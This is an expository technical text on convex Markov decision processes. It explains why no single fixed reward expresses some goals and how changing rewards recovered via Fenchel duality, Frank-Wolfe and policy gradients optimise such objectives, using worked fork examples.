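The proof uses the fact that the return of the single reward is linear in the occupancy measure $d$. This return must stay the same whenever all the $J_i$ stay the same, since the ranking depends on nothing else. A linear function with this property is a linear combination of the $J_i$, up to a constant. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about how a group should choose under uncertainty.

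The condition excludes ranking policies by their lowest return, except where one objective is always the lowest. If one person in the fork benefits from time on the left and another from time on the right, this rule ranks $p=1/2$ above both $p=0$ and $p=1$. Every weighted sum of their returns either ranks one of those two ends highest or ranks all values of $p$ equally. The condition also excludes lexicographic rankings, in which the second objective only breaks ties in the first, because it requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. In a finite MDP, if we add a small enough multiple of the second reward to the first, the optimal policies are exactly the lexicographically best ones, but some of the other policies are misranked.

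For risk, Skalse and Abate consider an agent that values each run by a concave function of its return, such as the logarithm, and so may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two fixed rewards rank all conceivable runs the same way, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. No fixed reward can therefore produce a return equal to the logarithm of another reward's return. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where each path leads to its own end state, a designer who knows the tree can use a fixed reward to give each path any value.

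The last class is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". If the designer knows the environment, they can list the states from which return is impossible and penalise them. But no single fixed reward works in all environments, unless the modal part of the task makes no difference. A concave $F$ doesn't help, because the problem is that the designer doesn't know the environment.

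### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

The reward hypothesis, due to the RL researcher Richard Sutton, is that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what one must assume about goals for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Four of their axioms come from the expected-utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

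- Completeness: for any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

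The fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns time. If $u$ is the utility of a history and $t\cdot A$ means "first the step $t$, then $A$", it requires

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big],\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le1.$$

Adding the same first step to two futures may weaken a preference between them but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a fixed reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents a preference if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had earlier found in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the usual undiscounted sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

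The two-state task violates the fifth axiom because the opening step reverses the agent's preference. The agent should prefer the second action after taking the first, and the first after taking the second. The entropy goal in the fork violates independence. Under this goal, "always left" and "always right" are equally good. Independence then requires an even mixture of the two to be exactly as good as "always right", but the mixture is strictly better.

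The case for independence, and so against that preference, is strong if only one run will take place, because the agent then ends up on one side whichever policy it follows. The case is weaker if $d$ describes a population. When an electricity utility switches on half of its water heaters, the even split is the actual outcome, not a gamble between all on and all off. Independence applies to gambles between outcomes, so it does not rule out preferring the even split.

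### Rewards that depend on history or change during training

One response to these results is to let the reward depend on the history. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are then sufficient, because each step can be rewarded by the change in utility it brings, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$, where $h$ is the history so far. Such a reward can express the two-state task, since it can favour an action that differs from the previous one, and it can also express the logarithm of a run's return. However, the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, may need to remember the whole run, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

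A history-dependent reward cannot express the entropy goal either. The fork has only two possible runs, and if the reward gives them totals $G_L$ and $G_R$, the expected total is $pG_L+(1-p)G_R$. This is linear in $p$, so the argument behind the lemma still applies. Bowling and colleagues likewise find that constrained MDPs can violate independence and continuity, both of which even a history-dependent reward requires.

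A reward that changes during training does work. If the designer rewards the left in one round of training and the right in the next, the agent learns "always left" and then "always right", and an even mixture of the two policies has the occupancy of $p=1/2$. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, by Zahavy and colleagues, proves that a suitable sequence of rewards, each computed from the policies found so far, leads to an optimal average occupancy for a general convex MDP. The paper's title is therefore compatible with its lemma, which shows only that a single fixed reward may not work.

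Neither result settles whether reward maximisation is the right account of goals. In a convex MDP, the goal is $F$, and the rewards are a means of training towards it. Abel and colleagues similarly distinguish deciding what the task is from conveying it to an agent, and suggest treating reward as a way to do the second. In 2021, Silver and colleagues proposed the broader thesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. According to Skalse and Abate, Vamplew and colleagues responded in 2022 with qualitative arguments and biological evidence that multiple objectives are a better foundation for general intelligence. Because that dispute is partly about how minds work, it cannot be resolved by a lemma about occupancy measures.

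Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to the completeness axiom, which requires any two options to be ranked or tied. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. A reward cannot express this, because it always gives a ranking or a tie. The paper recommends being aware of what the axioms exclude and open to other ways of describing goals, but does not propose abandoning rewards. Convex MDPs address only part of this concern. They can violate the independence axiom, but $F(d)$ is still a single number, so any two policies are still ranked or tied.

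## How is a reward recovered from a convex objective?

A reward that changes during training can lead an ordinary RL algorithm to the optimum of a convex MDP, even where no fixed reward can. Zahavy and colleagues derive such rewards by rewriting the problem as a two-player game in which one player sets the reward and the other trains a policy to maximize it. In the simplest version of the game, each new reward is the gradient of the utility at the average occupancy measure of all earlier policies.

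### A concave function as the lowest of many flat ones

A concave curve such as $\sqrt x$ never rises above its tangent lines, and at each $x$ the lowest of these lines touches the curve. So one can describe the curve by its tangent lines, each with a slope and a constant, instead of by its heights. The tangent at $x=1$, for example, is $0.5x+0.5$.

The Fenchel conjugate supplies the constants. For a convex cost $f$ it is

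$$f^*(y)=\sup_x\,\big[\,y\cdot x-f(x)\,\big],$$

where $x$ ranges over all points at which $f$ is defined. Setting $f=-F$ and $y=-r$ gives the version for a concave utility:

$$c(r)=f^*(-r)=\sup_x\,\big[\,F(x)-r\cdot x\,\big].$$

This is the smallest constant that lifts the linear function $r\cdot x$ to the height of $F$ or above it everywhere. For the square root, $c(r)=1/(4r)$, which gives the constant 0.5 for the slope 0.5. Taking the conjugate twice returns the original function if $f$ is convex and meets a mild continuity condition. For a concave $F$ this means that

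$$F(d)=\min_r\,\big[\,r\cdot d+c(r)\,\big].$$

Here $r$ has one entry for each state-action pair, like a reward, and $r\cdot d$ is the return of a policy with occupancy $d$ under that reward. The utility at any occupancy $d$ is therefore the minimum over $r$ of this return plus a term that does not depend on $d$.

### The game and the minimax swap

Substituting this expression into the convex MDP gives

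$$\max_{d\in\mathcal K}F(d)=\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\ \min_r\ \big[\,r\cdot d+c(r)\,\big].$$

This is a zero-sum game in which the policy player chooses an occupancy $d$ to make the bracket large and the cost player chooses a reward $r$ to make it small. The name "cost player" comes from Zahavy and colleagues, who minimise $f$ and let this player choose a cost vector $\lambda=-r$. The cost player only needs to consider gradients of $F$ at points of the polytope, or limits of such gradients. Wang, Abernethy and Levy (2021) prove in *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* that the set of these gradients and limits is convex.

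The bracket is linear in $d$ and convex in $r$, and the polytope is closed and bounded, so the minimax theorem allows the two operations to change places:

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal K}F(d)=\min_r\ \Big[\,\max_{d\in\mathcal K} r\cdot d\;+\;c(r)\,\Big].$$

On the right-hand side, the policy player responds to a fixed reward $r$. The constant $c(r)$ doesn't affect the response, so the inner maximisation is an ordinary RL problem. For any $r$, adding $c(r)$ to the best return under $r$ gives an upper bound on the utility that any policy can reach.

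In the fork, the utility $F(d)=\log d(\text{left})+\log d(\text{right})$ is highest at $p=1/2$, where it equals $2\log 0.45\approx-1.60$. Its constant is $c(r)=-\log r_L-\log r_R-2$. With rewards of 4.44 on the left and 1.48 on the right, the best return is 4 and the constant is about $-3.88$, so their sum, 0.12, is an upper bound on the utility of any policy. With rewards of 2.22 on both sides, every policy earns a return of 2 and the constant is $-3.60$, so the bound is $-1.60$, which equals the optimum.

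The swap finds the best achievable utility and the reward that certifies it, but not the policy, because under equal rewards of 2.22 every value of $p$ gives the policy player the same payoff. The two players have to play repeatedly to find the policy.

### Why the reward is a gradient

Suppose that the players have completed $k-1$ rounds, in which the policy player chose the occupancies $d_1,\dots,d_{k-1}$. One simple strategy for the cost player is "follow the leader" (FTL), which means choosing the reward that would have done best against all past rounds together. That reward minimises

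$$\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big[\,r\cdot d_j+c(r)\,\big]=(k-1)\,\big[\,r\cdot\bar d_{k-1}+c(r)\,\big],\qquad \bar d_{k-1}=\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}d_j.$$

The sum depends on the past only through the average occupancy $\bar d_{k-1}$, because the payoff is linear in $d$. The minimum of the last bracket over $r$ is $F(\bar d_{k-1})$, and the minimising $r$ belongs to the flat function that touches $F$ at $\bar d_{k-1}$. If $F$ is differentiable, its slope there is the gradient, so

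$$r_k=\nabla F(\bar d_{k-1}).$$

This is the recovered reward. Where $F$ has a kink, as the minimum of two returns does, several linear functions touch it from above, and the slope of any of them (a supergradient) can serve as the reward. The formula printed by Zahavy and colleagues omits the division by $k-1$ that makes $\bar d$ an occupancy measure.

The policy player's simplest strategy is the best response, which means running an ordinary RL algorithm on $r_k$ until it finds an optimal policy. This is possible because the policy player moves after the cost player and so knows the current reward.

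### The meta-algorithm

Zahavy and colleagues adapt a general scheme that Abernethy and Wang proposed in 2017 for convex optimisation. They call it a meta-algorithm because the user supplies an algorithm for each player:

```
Input: utility F, number of rounds K,
       a cost player and a policy player
for k = 1, ..., K:
    r_k = reward chosen by the cost player,
          given d_1, ..., d_(k-1)
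    d_k = occupancy of the policy that the
          policy player trains on r_k
return (d_1 + ... + d_K) / K
```

The first round has no history, so the reward is arbitrary. In the fork, suppose the reward is equal on both sides, which makes every policy a best response, and the policy player chooses $p=0.25$. From then on, the cost player uses follow-the-leader. The gradient of $\log d(\text{left})+\log d(\text{right})$ is $1/d(\text{left})$ on the left, $1/d(\text{right})$ on the right and zero at the start. At $p=0.25$ the occupancies are 0.225 on the left and 0.675 on the right, so the rewards are 4.44 and 1.48 and the best response is "always left". The next rounds run as follows.

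| Round | Average $p$ so far | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Best response | New average $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 4.44 | 1.48 | always left | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1.78 | 2.96 | always right | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 2.67 | 1.90 | always left | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.563 | 1.98 | 2.54 | always right | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 2.47 | 2.02 | always left | 0.542 |

The side occupied less than half of the time so far has the higher reward, so the best response alternates between the two sides. After $K$ rounds the average differs from 1/2 by exactly $1/(4K)$. The average therefore converges to the randomised optimum, even though every policy after the first is deterministic.

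### Regret and the guarantee

The general guarantee relies on the idea of regret from online learning, the study of repeated decisions whose consequences become known only afterwards. A player's average regret is the difference between its average loss per round and the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight. The cost player's loss in round $k$ is the payoff $r\cdot d_k+c(r)$, and the policy player's loss is the negative of the payoff. (Zahavy and colleagues' printed definitions exchange the two losses. Wang and colleagues have them the right way round.) Their average regrets are

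$$R_{\text{cost}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big[r_k\cdot d_k+c(r_k)\big]-\min_r\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big[r\cdot d_k+c(r)\big],$$

$$R_{\text{policy}}=\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k\cdot d-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k\cdot d_k.$$

If $d^*$ is an optimal occupancy, then

$$F(d^*)-F(\bar d_K)\ \le\ R_{\text{policy}}+R_{\text{cost}}.$$

The proof compares both sides of the bound with the average payoff $A=\frac1K\sum_k[r_k\cdot d_k+c(r_k)]$. The best single reward in hindsight would have given an average payoff of $\min_r[r\cdot\bar d_K+c(r)]=F(\bar d_K)$, so $A=F(\bar d_K)+R_{\text{cost}}$. If the policy player had chosen $d^*$ in every round, each payoff would have been at least $F(d^*)$, because every function $r_k\cdot d+c(r_k)$ lies on or above $F$. Therefore $A\ge F(d^*)-R_{\text{policy}}$. Combining this inequality with the expression for $A$ gives the bound.

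A best-responding policy player does at least as well in each round as any fixed policy, so its regret is never positive and the bound depends only on the cost player. If $F$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a bounded rate, the cost player's loss is strongly convex, and Wang and colleagues show that FTL's average regret falls like $(\log K)/K$. If the loss is linear in $r$, FTL can keep switching between extreme rewards, and its average regret may not vanish. Online mirror descent (OMD) avoids this by moving the reward gradually from its previous value, and its average regret falls like $1/\sqrt K$. Some policy players also have average regret of this order because they make only one update per round instead of solving an RL problem completely. With such players, the gap is of order $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds, each of which may require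 a long training run.

The bound is loose in the fork. After two rounds, the policy player's regret is 0 and the cost player's is 0.92, but the true gap is only 0.06. The gap later shrinks roughly like $1/(4K^2)$. The logarithm is not smooth near zero, so the general result does not directly cover this utility. But the average stays between 0.25 and 0.625 throughout, where the utility is smooth.

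If the utility $F$ is not concave, the players can still play the game, but they optimise the lowest concave function above $F$. Suppose the utility in the fork is $(p-\tfrac12)^2$, so that "always left" and "always right" are both optimal with a score of $\tfrac14$. The lowest concave function above it is the constant $\tfrac14$, so the game treats the mixture $p=1/2$ as optimal even though its utility is 0. Zahavy and colleagues point out that the utility of the mixture is still a lower bound on the optimum, and that the best return under any reward, plus that reward's constant, is still an upper bound.

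### Why the output is the mixture

The guarantee applies to $F(\bar d_K)$, the utility of the average occupancy, and no similar guarantee holds for the last policy. In the fork, whether the algorithm stops after 6 rounds or 1000, the last policy is deterministic and never visits one of the two sides, so its utility is $\log 0$, or minus infinity.

An even mixture of the $K$ policies has exactly the average occupancy $\bar d_K$, and so does the stationary policy computed from $\bar d_K$. After six rounds of the fork, this stationary policy has $p=0.542$. Storing the occupancies therefore removes the need to keep six sets of network weights, although occupancies are difficult to estimate in a large environment.

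The guarantee covers the occupancy of a mixture because of the method used, not because convex MDPs require it. Lin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a mixture, and they contrast it with 2023 work on concave utilities under constraints, where the guarantee covers the last policy. An algorithm can achieve a last-policy guarantee if it changes the policy gradually instead of jumping from one corner of the polytope to another.

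### What the recovered rewards look like

The gradient is usually easy to write down. In the table, $\bar d$ is the average occupancy so far, and the rewards omit constants.

| Goal | Utility $F(d)$ | Recovered reward at $\bar d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | $r\cdot d$ | $r$ |
| Even coverage of states | $-\sum_s d(s)\log d(s)$ | $-\log \bar d(s)$ |
| Matching a target $q$ | $-\mathrm{KL}(d\,\Vert\,q)$ | $\log q(s)-\log\bar d(s)$ |
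| Imitating an expert | $-\tfrac12\lVert d-d_E\rVert_2^2$ | $d_E(s,a)-\bar d(s,a)$ |
| A concave function $W$ of several returns | $W(J_1,\dots,J_k)$ | $\sum_i \frac{\partial W}{\partial J_i}\, r_i(s,a)$ |

For ordinary RL the gradient is constant, so the game reduces to solving one problem. The entropy reward is highest in the states that earlier policies visited least. In the fork at $p=0.25$, it is 1.49 on the left and 0.39 on the right. The imitation reward is positive wherever the expert spends more time than the learner has so far. If the expert goes left with probability 2/3, it spends 0.6 of its time on the left and 0.3 on the right, and the rewards at $p=0.25$ are $0.375$ and $-0.375$. This reward is zero everywhere once the learner's average occupancy matches the expert's.

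Many other rewards would do equally well. Adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change the best response, as the published version of the paper by Zahavy and colleagues notes, because the total occupancy is always one. For this reason the table leaves out the $-1$ that differentiating the entropy produces. The conservation law for occupancies gives a much larger family. For any function $\varphi$ of the state, replacing $r(s,a)$ by

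$$r(s,a)+\varphi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\varphi(s')$$

adds $(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)\varphi(s)$ to the return of every policy. This is the same number for all of them, so their ranking does not change. A recovered reward is therefore a training signal for one round, and its entries should not be read as the value that the designer places on each state.

At the optimum, policies can also tie under the recovered reward, as they do in the fork. This is easier to understand if we read $d$ as the distribution of a crowd. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* identifies the gradient of $F$ with the reward of an individual in a mean-field game. Suppose a large crowd takes the fork, and each side gives a reward of $1/d$, where $d$ is the share of the crowd that chooses it. An even split is an equilibrium because both sides then give the same reward, so nobody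 gains by switching, but nobody has a positive reason to keep the split even either.

### Frank-Wolfe

Combining an FTL cost player with a best-responding policy player reproduces a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. To maximise a smooth concave function over a convex set, it repeatedly replaces the function by its flat approximation at the current point, finds the best point for that approximation, and moves part of the way there:

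$$d_{k+1}=\arg\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\nabla F(\bar d_k)\cdot d,\qquad \bar d_{k+1}=(1-\alpha_k)\,\bar d_k+\alpha_k\,d_{k+1}.$$

With step size $\alpha_k=1/(k+1)$, $\bar d_k$ is the plain average, and the iteration is the one in the fork table. *Convexifying Mean-Field Control* (2026), which applies Frank-Wolfe to the control of large populations, points out that the method's main convenience is that it needs no projection. Other gradient methods can leave the feasible set and then have to project back onto it, but Frank-Wolfe only averages feasible points. Its efficiency depends on how hard the linear subproblem is, and in a convex MDP that subproblem is ordinary RL, for which good algorithms exist.

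The step size affects how fast the method converges. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (2018) summarises Abernethy and Wang's interpretation of Frank-Wolfe as a repeated game, and shows that giving later rounds more weight removes the factor $\log K$ from the bound. *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for the step size $2/(k+2)$ and occupancy measures that sum to the run length $T$. If the measure sums to one, the same argument bounds the gap by $8L/(k+2)$, where $L$ measures how fast the gradient can change.

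An industrial example shows the whole procedure. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) concerns the allocation of containers in warehouses. Its Frank-Wolfe loop trains a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, on every recovered reward, and reads a single policy back from the final average. It stops when

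$$\nabla F(\bar d_k)\cdot(d_{k+1}-\bar d_k)\le\epsilon.$$

This quantity is an upper bound on the remaining gap, because a concave function never rises above its tangent approximation. At $p=0.25$ in the fork, the bound is 2 and the true gap is 0.29. After six rounds, the bound is 0.18 and the true gap is 0.007. The rule is therefore safe but can prolong training unnecessarily. The warehouse algorithm's step size is 1 in the first iteration. With the fork's logarithmic utility, that step would move the average to "always left", where the utility is minus infinity.

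Other variants choose the step more carefully. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses exact line search, which moves to the best point on the segment between the current average and the new policy. In the fork this reaches $p=1/2$ in one step, since the optimum lies between 0.25 and 1. Fully corrective Frank-Wolfe recomputes the best weights for all policies collected so far. If $F$ is smooth and strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards at some minimum rate everywhere, the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round because the polytope has flat sides, which is much faster than $1/K$. Entropy does not meet these conditions without modification because its gradient is unbounded near zero.

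Wang and colleagues derive gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated methods from the same game by changing the two players' algorithms. The accelerated methods reach a gap of order $1/K^2$ for smooth functions, but their policy player must make controlled partial moves within the polytope. Frank-Wolfe can instead use any RL algorithm that solves the current problem.

### Apprenticeship learning and GAIL

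The "projection" algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on apprenticeship learning repeatedly trains a policy on the reward $d_E-\bar d$ and adds that policy to the mixture. It is essentially Frank-Wolfe and, despite its name, projects nothing onto the polytope. The "max-margin" algorithm in the same work is exactly the fully corrective variant of Frank-Wolfe. Zahavy and colleagues think this explains why it converged faster in Abbeel and Ng's experiments.

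If the learner minimises the distance $\lVert d-d_E\rVert$ itself rather than its square, the Fenchel conjugate gives the game a direct interpretation:

$$-\lVert d-d_E\rVert=\min_{\lVert r\rVert_*\le1}\ \big[\,r\cdot d-r\cdot d_E\,\big].$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the dual norm, which limits the size of the reward. The cost player picks the permitted reward on which the learner falls furthest short of the expert, and the learner then trains on it. The choice of distance determines which rewards are permitted. For example, if the distance is the largest difference in any single entry, the absolute values of the rewards can sum to at most one, so the cost player concentrates them on the entries where the learner and expert differ most.

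In this version the cost player's loss is linear in $r$, and follow-the-leader may fail on linear losses. Syed and Schapire's 2008 multiplicative-weights algorithm therefore updates the reward with a form of online mirror descent, while the policy player best-responds. A later online version replaces the best response with gradual policy updates.

GAIL rewards the agent for states in which its classifier mistakes the agent for the expert. Zahavy and colleagues obtain the same reward from GAIL's convex objective, the average KL divergence of the two occupancies from their midpoint. The recovered reward is, up to a constant and a positive factor,

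$$-\log\frac{\bar d(s)}{\bar d(s)+d_E(s)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that a visit to $s$ came from the agent, if agent and expert are equally likely beforehand. A perfect classifier would output this probability, so training the classifier amounts to estimating the gradient. GAIL thus corresponds to an FTL cost player and a policy player that updates gradually. The correspondence is looser than for Frank-Wolfe because, in practice, GAIL also updates its classifier gradually instead of retraining it on the average of all past policies.

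DIAYN, which maximises the divergence between several skills, rewards a skill for visiting states that reveal which skill is running. This reward is the gradient of the same expression with the opposite sign. The published version of the paper added a correction term to the reward, but a later version withdraws it. The first derivation omitted each skill's effect on the common average in the denominators of the other skills' terms, which cancels the correction. The convergence guarantee doesn't apply to DIAYN in either version, since its objective is not concave.

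### Convex constraints

Zahavy and colleagues extend the game to problems of the form

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal K}F(d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(d)\le0,\quad i=1,\dots,m,$$

where each $g_i$ is convex. The usual first step is to attach a price $\mu_i\ge0$ to each constraint and subtract $\sum_i\mu_i g_i(d)$ from the utility. Replacing $F$ and every $g_i$ by flat functions, as before, leads to products of a price $\mu_i$ and a slope $v_i$. These products spoil the convexity that the minimax theorem requires. Treating the product $\zeta_i=\mu_iv_i$ as a variable of its own restores it, and the payoff becomes

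$$\Big(r-\sum_i\zeta_i\Big)\cdot d\;+\;c(r)\;+\;\sum_i\mu_i\,g_i^*(\zeta_i/\mu_i).$$

The policy player still receives a single reward per round, now the reward for the utility minus a penalty for each constraint. When the slopes are gradients, this reward is $\nabla F(\bar d)-\sum_i\mu_i\nabla g_i(\bar d)$.

In the fork, a step on the left again earns 1, a step on the right earns 0.5, and the agent may spend at most 0.6 of its time on the left. The policy player trains on a reward of $1-\mu$ for the left and 0.5 for the right. After each round, the cost player raises $\mu$ by the amount by which the latest policy exceeded the limit, or lowers it by the amount left unused, without going below zero. Starting at $\mu=0$, the agent goes left and spends 0.9 of its time there, so $\mu$ rises to 0.3. The left is still worth more, so the agent goes left again and $\mu$ rises to 0.6. Now the agent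 goes right, $\mu$ falls back to 0, and the cycle repeats. The agent goes left in two rounds out of three, so the average is $p=2/3$, which is the constrained optimum. The mixture of policies satisfies the limit even though each "always left" policy in it exceeds the limit.

The cost player can't follow the leader here, because its best Lagrange multiplier is infinite if the average so far violates a constraint. Zahavy and colleagues therefore suggest OMD for all of the cost player's variables together. As an alternative, they describe a three-player game in which a separate player sets the multipliers, but they don't analyse its regret. The warehouse algorithm has a similar nested structure, in which a "regulator" sets the multipliers and the learner runs a full Frank-Wolfe loop for each setting.

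### The experiment

The paper itself contains little evidence that this works with neural networks. In an appendix, Zahavy and colleagues report one experiment with Impala, a deep RL algorithm that trains on data from many copies of the environment at once. The environment, Deep Sea, has a single positive reward, which the agent reaches only by taking exactly the right sequence of actions. They trained the agent to maximise the environment's reward while keeping the entropy of its occupancy measure above half the maximum possible value. They estimated the occupancy by counting visits to states and used FTL for the cost player, despite the difficulty with constraints that they describe.

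Plain Impala performed poorly. With the entropy constraint, it did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, which explores by training several value estimates and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Zahavy and colleagues found this surprising because their agent doesn't represent uncertainty. It is less surprising given that the recovered reward encourages the agent to reach rarely visited states, and Deep Sea tests whether an agent reaches such states. The experiment didn't compare the constraint with a simple bonus for low visit counts, so it doesn't show whether the constraint adds anything beyond such a bonus.

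The paper shows the results only as a plot, and its checklist describes the experiments as a proof of concept on simple grid worlds, with a basic agent and no tuning. The results suggest that an existing deep RL algorithm can work with a reward that changes during training, at least where visits are easy to count.

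## How are convex objectives optimised when the environment is unknown or large?

In ordinary RL, the environment supplies a reward at every step, whereas the recovered reward $\nabla F(d)$ in a convex MDP depends on the occupancy of the policy being trained. If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it has to estimate this occupancy from sample runs, so errors in the estimate cause errors in the reward.

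### How estimation error enters the reward

When the goal is to maximise the entropy of state visits, the recovered reward is $-\log d(s)$, up to a constant. Its slope is $-1/d(s)$, so it is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated occupancy of rarely visited states. Suppose the estimate is too high by 0.001. This lowers the reward by about 0.002 in a state with true occupancy 0.45, but by $\log 2\approx0.69$ in a state with true occupancy 0.001, where the error doubles the estimate.

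Rare states also have the noisiest estimates. Among 1,000 independent samples of the agent's state, a state with occupancy 0.001 appears once on average. With probability 0.37 it doesn't appear at all, and its estimated reward is then infinite. Averaging over many rounds doesn't remove the errors, because $-\log x$ is convex, so even if the occupancy estimate is right on average, the reward computed from it is too high on average.

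With the small constant $\tau$ that Lin and colleagues add to each occupancy inside the entropy, the reward stays finite and its error satisfies

$$\max_{s,a}|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)|\ \le\ L\sum_{s,a}|\hat d(s,a)-d(s,a)|,\qquad L=\frac1\tau.$$

Smoothing also weakens the incentive to visit the rarest states. With $\tau=0.01$, states with occupancies of 0.001 and 0.0001 have rewards of 4.51 and 4.60, compared with 6.91 and 9.21 without smoothing.

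The learner has less to estimate when the utility is a smooth concave function of a few returns. It needs only those returns to compute the reward, and it can estimate each one by averaging over runs, however many states there are.

### The policy gradient theorem

In large problems, the policy $\pi_\theta$ usually depends on parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and the learner improves them by following the gradient of the utility. By the chain rule,

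$$\nabla_\theta F(d_\theta)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta d_\theta(s,a),\qquad r=\nabla F(d_\theta).$$

If we hold $r$ fixed, the right-hand side is the gradient of an ordinary return. The standard policy gradient theorem therefore applies, and gives

$$\nabla_\theta F(d_\theta)=\sum_s d_\theta(s)\sum_a Q_r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $Q_r(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of recovered rewards if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_\theta$. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, prove the theorem in this form. It is the ordinary policy gradient with the recovered reward in place of the reward. The learner must recompute $r$ after each update, but it never has to differentiate $r$ itself. The theorem requires $F$ to be differentiable but not concave.

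In the fork at $p=0.25$, the entropy reward is 1.10 higher on the left than on the right. The agent collects this reward from the second step onwards, and the discount weights of those steps add up to 9, so the return from going left is $9\times1.10=9.9$ higher than from going right. The start has occupancy 0.1, so the gradient with respect to $p$ is $0.1\times9.9=0.99$. Differentiating the entropy directly gives $0.9\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is also 0.99 at $p=0.25$.

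Zhang and colleagues had derived the gradient less directly in 2020. They wanted to avoid estimating the occupancy, because estimates of a distribution over a large space converge slowly. Their method solves

$$\max_x\ \min_r\ \Big[J(\theta;r)+\delta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta;r)\cdot x+c(r)-\frac\delta2\lVert x\rVert^2\Big]$$

for a very small $\delta$, where $J(\theta;r)$ is the return of the current policy under the reward $r$, and $c(r)$ is the constant from the two-player game. The first two terms approximate the return after a small step $\delta x$. Adding $c(r)$ and minimising over $r$ gives the utility of the new policy, so the best $x$ is the gradient of the utility. The learner only has to estimate returns and their ordinary gradients. The expected squared error falls like $1/n$ with the number of runs $n$, apart from an error caused by cutting each run short.

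However, if the utility is smooth and the learner solves this problem exactly on a fixed set of runs, it gets the same gradient as it would by counting visits in those runs and computing the recovered reward from the counts. The method therefore computes the gradient differently but doesn't extract more information from the data.

### When gradient ascent finds the best policy

The utility is concave in the occupancy but generally not in the policy's parameters, so gradient ascent might stop at a poor policy. Zhang and colleagues give conditions that rule this out.

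Let $d$ be the current occupancy and $d^*$ an optimal one. Because $F$ is concave, moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way from $d$ to $d^*$ raises the utility by at least $\eta\,[F(d^*)-F(d)]$. Every occupancy along the way belongs to some policy. Suppose that each occupancy corresponds to exactly one setting of the parameters, and that the distance between two settings is at most $\ell$ times the distance between their occupancies. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two occupancies, then the parameters move by at most $\eta\ell D$. The gain per unit of movement is therefore at least

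$$\frac{F(d^*)-F(d)}{\ell D}.$$

This is positive unless $d$ is already optimal, so gradient ascent can't get stuck below the optimum. The proof also assumes that the allowed parameters and their occupancies form closed convex sets, and that the derivative of the occupancy with respect to the parameters changes at a bounded rate.

The conditions hold if the policy stores each action probability separately and every state has a positive chance of being the starting state. In the two-decision example, the agent earns a reward only if it moves right in the first state and then up in the second. If every run starts in the first state, correcting only one of the moves gains nothing, so a policy that makes neither move has a gradient of zero even though it is the worst possible policy. If some runs start in the second state, moving up there becomes worthwhile, which then makes moving right in the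 first state worthwhile too. Giving every state a positive chance of being the starting state also keeps each state's occupancy above a positive minimum, which limits the size of the entropy reward.

If the learner knows the gradient exactly and the gradient changes at a rate of at most $M$, Zhang and colleagues show that after $k$ steps the gap to the optimum is at most

$$\frac{4M\ell^2D^2}{k+1}.$$

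If the utility is also strongly concave, with curvature at least $\kappa$, each step multiplies the gap by at most $1-1/(1+M\ell^2/\kappa)$. For example, if $M\ell^2/\kappa=99$, each step removes at least 1% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a general utility can be easier to optimise than an ordinary return, which has no curvature. This comparison covers only the number of gradient steps, not the runs needed to estimate each gradient.

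The one-to-one condition is much harder to satisfy with other policies. A softmax policy gives each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Adding the same number to every score in a state doesn't change the policy, so many sets of scores give the same occupancy measure. A deterministic policy would also require infinite differences between scores. For softmax policies, Zhang and colleagues remove the redundant direction and keep the scores bounded. They leave broader families of policies to future work.

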